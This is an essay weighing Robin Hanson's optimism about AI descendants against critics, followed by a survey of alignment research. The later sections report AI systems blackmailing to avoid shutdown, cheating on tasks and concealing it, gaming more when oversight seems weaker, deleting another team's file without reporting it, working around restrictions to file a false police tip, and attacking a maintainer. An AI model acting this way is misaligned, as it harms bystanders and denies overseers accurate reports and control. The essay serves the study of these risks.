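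Mowshowitz also argued that strong competition makes things alike and uses up slack, the spare time and wealth people now spend as they please. Hanson replied that work needs a lot of play, because people have to experiment. He added that life is highly varied, though someone reasoning from first principles might have predicted a single best organism that floats on water and absorbs sunlight. He expects a larger economy to have more niches and more legacies. He told Aaronson that laughter, love, law and markets exist because they serve functions, so some version of each should last. Carlsmith doubts that variety is enough. He asks whether a diverse ecosystem of office supplies would be much better than a universe of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal.

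In his replies, Hanson argues more convincingly for variety than for kindness. Cities stay where they are because moving them is expensive and nobody gains by moving alone. Laughter may last if AIs still need whatever it does for us. But kindness to people who can give nothing back keeps using resources, and AIs that dropped it would have more left for growth. Shared property law is more likely to last, since AIs that used it among themselves would be worse off if they abandoned it. Hanson's long-run case therefore depends much more on law than on inherited feeling.

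### Cultural drift

In recent years Hanson has come to want AI partly because it would bring strong competition. He hopes it will solve cultural drift, his term for shared norms changing without enough selection to keep them adaptive. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines a talk he gave in 2024. He argued that selection between cultures, like selection between species, matters more than selection within them. Over the last couple of centuries the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war, which used to eliminate failing cultures, have become rarer. The remaining cultures still change, but with much less selection to remove the bad changes.

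In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson predicts that world population will start to fall in a few decades and that innovation will then pause for a long time. Within a few centuries, small fertile groups such as the Amish and the strictly Orthodox Jewish Haredim would displace today's dominant culture. These groups have long doubled every two decades, a rate at which 400,000 people would become about 410 million in two centuries. Hanson thought about 70 years' worth of innovation remained before the pause and that human-level AI would most likely not arrive in time. A reader objected that 70 years is a very long time given what AIs can already do, and the pace of progress supports that objection.

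If digital minds arrive in time, firms could multiply them wherever they were profitable, and competition among them would restart selection. Hanson writes in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* that most people oppose letting capitalism control much more of human life but seem more willing to let it control AIs. He fears that people who love AIs will shield them from the market, or that people who fear them will pass laws "slaving AI to human culture". By July 2026, he thought drift might end soon after AIs replace humans wholesale in the economy, as he wrote in *The End of Culture*.

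This hope is in tension with the reassurance Hanson offered in 2023, when he said people had less to fear from AIs because AIs would inherit our culture. He now says that our culture is failing and that AIs could do better by evolving away from it, which he expects to happen quickly. Both claims can be true, since AIs could start with our values and later leave them behind. But inheritance would then protect people only at first, and Hanson opposes the controls that might prolong that protection. A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

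Hanson finds it inexplicable that anyone expects AI cultures descended from ours to exterminate humans soon. When a reader pressed him, he replied that industrial societies haven't exterminated traditional farmers and that farmers didn't exterminate all foragers. One response was that foragers survived mainly in places that farmers couldn't easily reach or didn't want, so few of them kept good land.

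### Does descent give a reason to care?

Hanson minds all this less than his critics do because he sees AIs as our descendants, whose success is partly ours. The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that he confuses different kinds of inheritance by counting culture among our "genes". AIs will probably inherit our memes, the units of culture that people copy from one another, but not our DNA. Hanson calls hostility to AI an evolutionary mistake, but the blogger sees it as one lineage's hostility to a competing one. The post adds that selection doesn't favour loyalty to everything Hanson's definition counts as a descendant, which would include the gut bacteria that people excrete.

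The bacteria are not a problem for Hanson, because he ranks descendants partly by how much they inherit. The point about lineages is harder to answer, because in his own work on drift he measures success partly by births. The same blogger quotes him as calling fertility the clearest proof of biologically maladaptive drift, and replies that "drift" is the wrong word, because in biology it means the absence of selection, whereas here selection favours memes that divert people's resources away from having children. If cultural descendants count fully, a culture that spreads while its people have fewer children is succeeding. Hanson could answer that a culture dies out if it runs out of people, but that is true only until AIs can carry it on.

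Evolution may not settle what people should value. Aaronson told Hanson that only moral reasoning could determine which kinds of partiality to have. Hanson replied that a fact about evolution could be a moral reason. Aaronson then distinguished wanting your group to dominate from wanting it to continue existing, and said that many more people would defend the latter. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone only needs to defend wanting their group to continue existing.

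Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that even without AI, human values would drift until the future contained nothing we care about. He argues that this would be a reason to steer human values too. Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values, and that beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad too. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would have been glad on reflection. If Aristotle could have come to see that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reason did much to change values, so he can't easily argue that the Greeks would have come to approve of ours. On his account, they might have reflected carefully and still been horrified, and he advises us to take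 the same risk. His comparison with human descendants may show that people are inconsistent, but they could become consistent by worrying about both AIs and human descendants.

Hanson's case is stronger when he argues that steering would do too much harm. He told Mowshowitz that it would require some form of global governance, which is enormously dangerous and which humanity has little experience with. He fears a civilisation so afraid of change that it never leaves the solar system and slowly decays. He also expects little from waiting, since people in 1960 who had spent 20 years thinking about computers without building any would not have learned much. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* agrees that values could drift badly even if alignment succeeds, but thinks that finding out which changes are good is worth more than ten years out of a billion. Such a delay is very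 different from the permanent ban Hanson fears, provided that the institutions enforcing it eventually lift it.

*Don't Enslave Digital Minds* adds a moral objection to control. We teach children our culture and let them change it once they are adults. Many people would deny digital minds this freedom and keep them servile, which Hanson says "looks a lot like slavery to me". A reader imagined an AI that wanted only to clean houses. The reader said that letting it do so might not be slavery, but that they would hate a future in which every mind's values descended from that AI's. Hanson agreed about the cleaning but said the issue was whether such minds could evolve their own culture. He asked why anyone should be pickier about them than about human descendants. The reader answered that human descendants will at least have human emotions. Hanson replied that the range of human values was terrifying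 enough.

Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling future minds, but he doubts that all steering is brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips, and you divert it to a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral rules. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith adds that AI training today raises more serious concerns about brainwashing, because it doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch. Hanson's charge of slavery is therefore stronger against controlling an AI that already has lasting aims than against deciding what sort of AI to make.

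## 2025 and 2026: Whether training passes on human values

People can decide what sort of AI to make only if training gives an AI the values they intend. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that training shapes how an AI behaves during training, but that this behavior is a poor guide to what the AI will want once it is more capable and has more options. If they are right, AIs will not inherit human values, because training will not pass them on.

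### The taste for sucralose

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is human appetite. Natural selection in effect trained people to pass on their genes, which required eating nutritious food. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, they explain that evolution could not easily build a concept as complicated as nutrition into an ancestral brain. It could much more easily build in a liking for sweetness, and sweet foods were usually nourishing. The liking was a proxy, a simpler goal that normally leads to the same behaviour. Once people could invent foods, they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An observer who knew only what selection favoured would have struggled to predict that.

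Yudkowsky and Soares expect similar results from gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that its outputs score better. Gradient descent strengthens whatever raises the score most easily. The training data may also fit two goals equally well. If people reward answers that seem helpful, a model that learned to please them can score as well as one that learned to help. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is why chatbots flatter their users, including some who are losing touch with reality. A much more capable AI could rearrange the world to suit its proxies, as people did with food, and they expect the result to have no place for us.

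Hanson's first premise was that AIs learn from human culture. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether this makes AIs care more about the things people care about. They answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare it to a million monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but still won't produce it. The analogy assumes that only a tiny fraction of possible values are acceptable, as Yudkowsky had argued in "Value is Fragile".

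*Human Values Are Contingent* also rejects Hanson's comparison with bringing up children. It suggests that our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a model, which may be why we wince when someone drops a rock on their own toe. Culture worked on brains that already had this kind of sympathy. An AI doesn't start with a human-like brain, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself, and the same upbringing could give it quite different values.

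Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2023. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, which he argued is a different and harder task than being the person who writes it. A person just makes a mistake, but the model must work out which mistake that person will make. Similarly, an actress can reproduce all your errors without being as error-prone as you are. A critic replied that human brains also learn by prediction, since they predict what the senses will report. When computing power is limited, the most efficient way to predict a person's error may be to copy the process that caused it. We therefore can't judge how human a model's thinking is from the difficulty of its task, but Yudkowsky's point does mean that a model's fluent writing about kindness is weak evidence that it is kind.

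The journalist Clara Collier gives human training data more weight. In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book, she observes that when AIs have acted against people's interests, their motives have not been very alien. For example, AIs flatter users, which keeps them engaged and is profitable. "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to break up a journalist's marriage, behaving like a jealous ex-girlfriend. Collier adds that developers have since made such open hostility very rare. These cases support Hanson's claim that our AIs resemble us, but humanlike motives can still lead to harm.

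### Hanson's review

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objected that the book's argument proves too much, because it also applies to human descendants, who will change through selection too. As he paraphrases the argument, neither selection nor training reveals what a mind will want later, most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us, and joyful minds are rare. Hanson asks readers to divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a much bigger "them". We can't predict what "they" will want, so by the book's reasoning they will kill us, and we should prevent any future that contains them.

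Some people told Hanson that AIs differ because they might change faster. He replied that human culture will also change fairly fast, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than the rate at which creatures experience events. One reader pointed out that people now alive do have a reason, because an AI built next year could kill them, while very distant descendants can't. Others told Hanson that human desires are harder to change than AIs' desires, but he again pointed to how much culture can reshape people.

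He thought three of the book's claims were too strong: that joy is very rare among minds, that training predicts nothing about what AIs will later want, and that people can influence AIs only at the start. He thought people might instead have a long period in which to watch how AIs behave and reward what they like.

A commenter on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, whom Hanson addressed as an author of the book, wrote that most ways of banging iron together don't produce a good engine. That doesn't mean every change ruins an engine, the commenter said, because someone who understands engines can improve one, but random changes to the blueprint will surely break it. Similarly, fun survives if beings who love fun deliberately make others who love it. Hanson answered that the book did not discuss such knowledgeable changes, and asked whether they were supposed to be more feasible in human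 descendants than in AIs.

Hanson's question exposes a gap in the reply, since nobody has been engineering human culture either. But human descendants inherit brains that can already feel joy and sympathy, and culture adjusts what those brains care about. The makers of an AI have to create those capacities first, so much depends on how well they understand the effects of training.

Another reader thought Hanson had misread the book, which claims only that people can't reliably predict the details of what a mind will want. Hanson replied that predicting broad features would be enough, because makers could then give AIs broad values that the makers liked. When the review reappeared on another forum in January 2026, Falk Lieder argued that even the taste for sucralose was predictable, because any limited mind needs detectors for useful things such as calories. These detectors check only a few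 features, so a new substance with the same features will set them off. Erich Grunewald answered that this argument works for sweeteners but not for peacocks' tails, poetry or monasticism.

A different analogy favours Hanson more. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares training a model for a task to breeding animals rather than to natural selection. Breeders who want friendly dogs can select for friendliness directly and correct mistakes in the next litter. A dog can't work out that it is being tested, but another reader of Hanson's review argued that a sufficiently capable AI could, and that it would then behave well in training whatever its goals, so training would not favour good goals over bad ones.

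### What experiments have found

An AI can know human values without acting on them, or act on them only in familiar situations. Much of this knowledge comes from human text, which reflects more than one culture. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang gave psychological tests in English and Chinese to GPT and to ERNIE, a Chinese model. The models' answers put more weight on social relationships and context in Chinese, and more on the individual and analysis in English. The models had evidently absorbed cultural differences, but a questionnaire can't show how a model will behave when it is given work to do.

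Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a narrow task can easily undo a model's good conduct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained the finished model further, on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant inserts security flaws without telling the user. When they then asked it selected questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the wider misconduct did not appear.

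The control suggests that the model responded to what the act implied about the assistant's character. People likewise expect someone who secretly sabotages a customer to be bad in other ways. Hanson could fairly take this as a sign that models learn human moral categories, but a small amount of bad training was enough to move the model from the good category to the bad one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varies from question to question. They could partly predict its pattern from the model's internal activity before the fine-tuning, which is some evidence against the claim that training predicts nothing.

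Hanson's fourth premise was that AIs will pass their traits on to the AIs they build. Alex Cloud and colleagues tested something close to this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told one model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the first model instead had the misconduct that Betley and colleagues had produced, the second model acquired it too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect disappeared when the two models started from different base models. AIs can therefore inherit traits from closely related models, including bad ones, and a person who checks the training data may see nothing wrong with it.

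The most detailed evidence on teaching values comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the company reported that, in fictional dilemmas, models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this happened mainly because safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so when Claude had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on. They think this text included science fiction about AIs that misbehave, which is also part of the human culture AIs learn from. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

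Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptation in situations very similar to the test. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. They got the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text by using conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. That model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

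Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised the advice with access to the relevant part of the constitution, so it could explain good conduct before training made it behave that way. The improvements also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. But good results on one test did not always carry over to other situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone there, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

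OpenAI got a less encouraging result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, where its researchers added documents about AI behaviour partway through training. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse on tests that resembled them, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. On more realistic tests, models scored about the same whether the documents described good AIs or bad ones. If this holds generally, science fiction does less harm than Kutasov and colleagues suspect, and uplifting stories also help less. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

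### How much human data settles

Models that learned from human text don't all behave equally well, which suggests that learning from it isn't enough to make AIs behave well. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

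OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. All three models learned from vast amounts of human writing, so most of the gap must come from something else, such as later training or differences in ability. This weakens Hanson's first premise and strengthens his third, that makers choose, test and pay for acceptable behaviour. Developers can evidently get low rates of cheating on tests like these, though some have released models that cheat in more than half of runs.

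It is harder to tell whether the models know they are doing wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. AISI says its use of the word "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. But *Why do models task game* reports experiments in which one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, changed how much it gamed its tasks depending on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability.

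### Would the makers notice, and in time?

Hanson relies on makers to monitor their AIs. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", *Fortune* reported in October.

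Anthropic found the problem, published it and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, much as Hanson would expect of a firm with a reputation to protect. It said the impact was minimal. But these were its own models in its own tests and offices, where monitoring should be easiest, and it still took two months to find a false report to the police. Stokel-Walker described a similar case at AISI in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reporting in August 2026 that agents built on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during an evaluation.

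Hanson also expects most of the harm from misconduct to fall on makers and their customers. In Philadelphia, the false tip went to the police, who were neither makers nor customers. Anthropic (2026) describes another case, in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. These cases show why Hanson's argument needs the wider liability law he proposes, though liability can help only if someone traces the harm to its source.

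Makers also need time to correct what they find. In 2023, Hanson expected them to have decades before AIs could do most jobs. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

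The doubled pace of improvement in one company's models makes "decades" look much too long, and it gives people less time to react to AIs and reward the behaviour they like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer needs eight months to find and correct a fault in a model's values. If a successor arrives every twelve months, the developer can correct the fault before building on it. If progress doubles and a successor arrives every six months, the next model is already in use before the correction is ready. METR also found that Anthropic's risk report in August had understated the acceleration, so even a developer measuring its progress had misjudged how quickly that time was running out. The speedup is still a long way from foom, in which a single AI outgrows the rest of the world, and it doesn't show that AIs can do most jobs, many of which consist of tasks that nobody has specified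 well.
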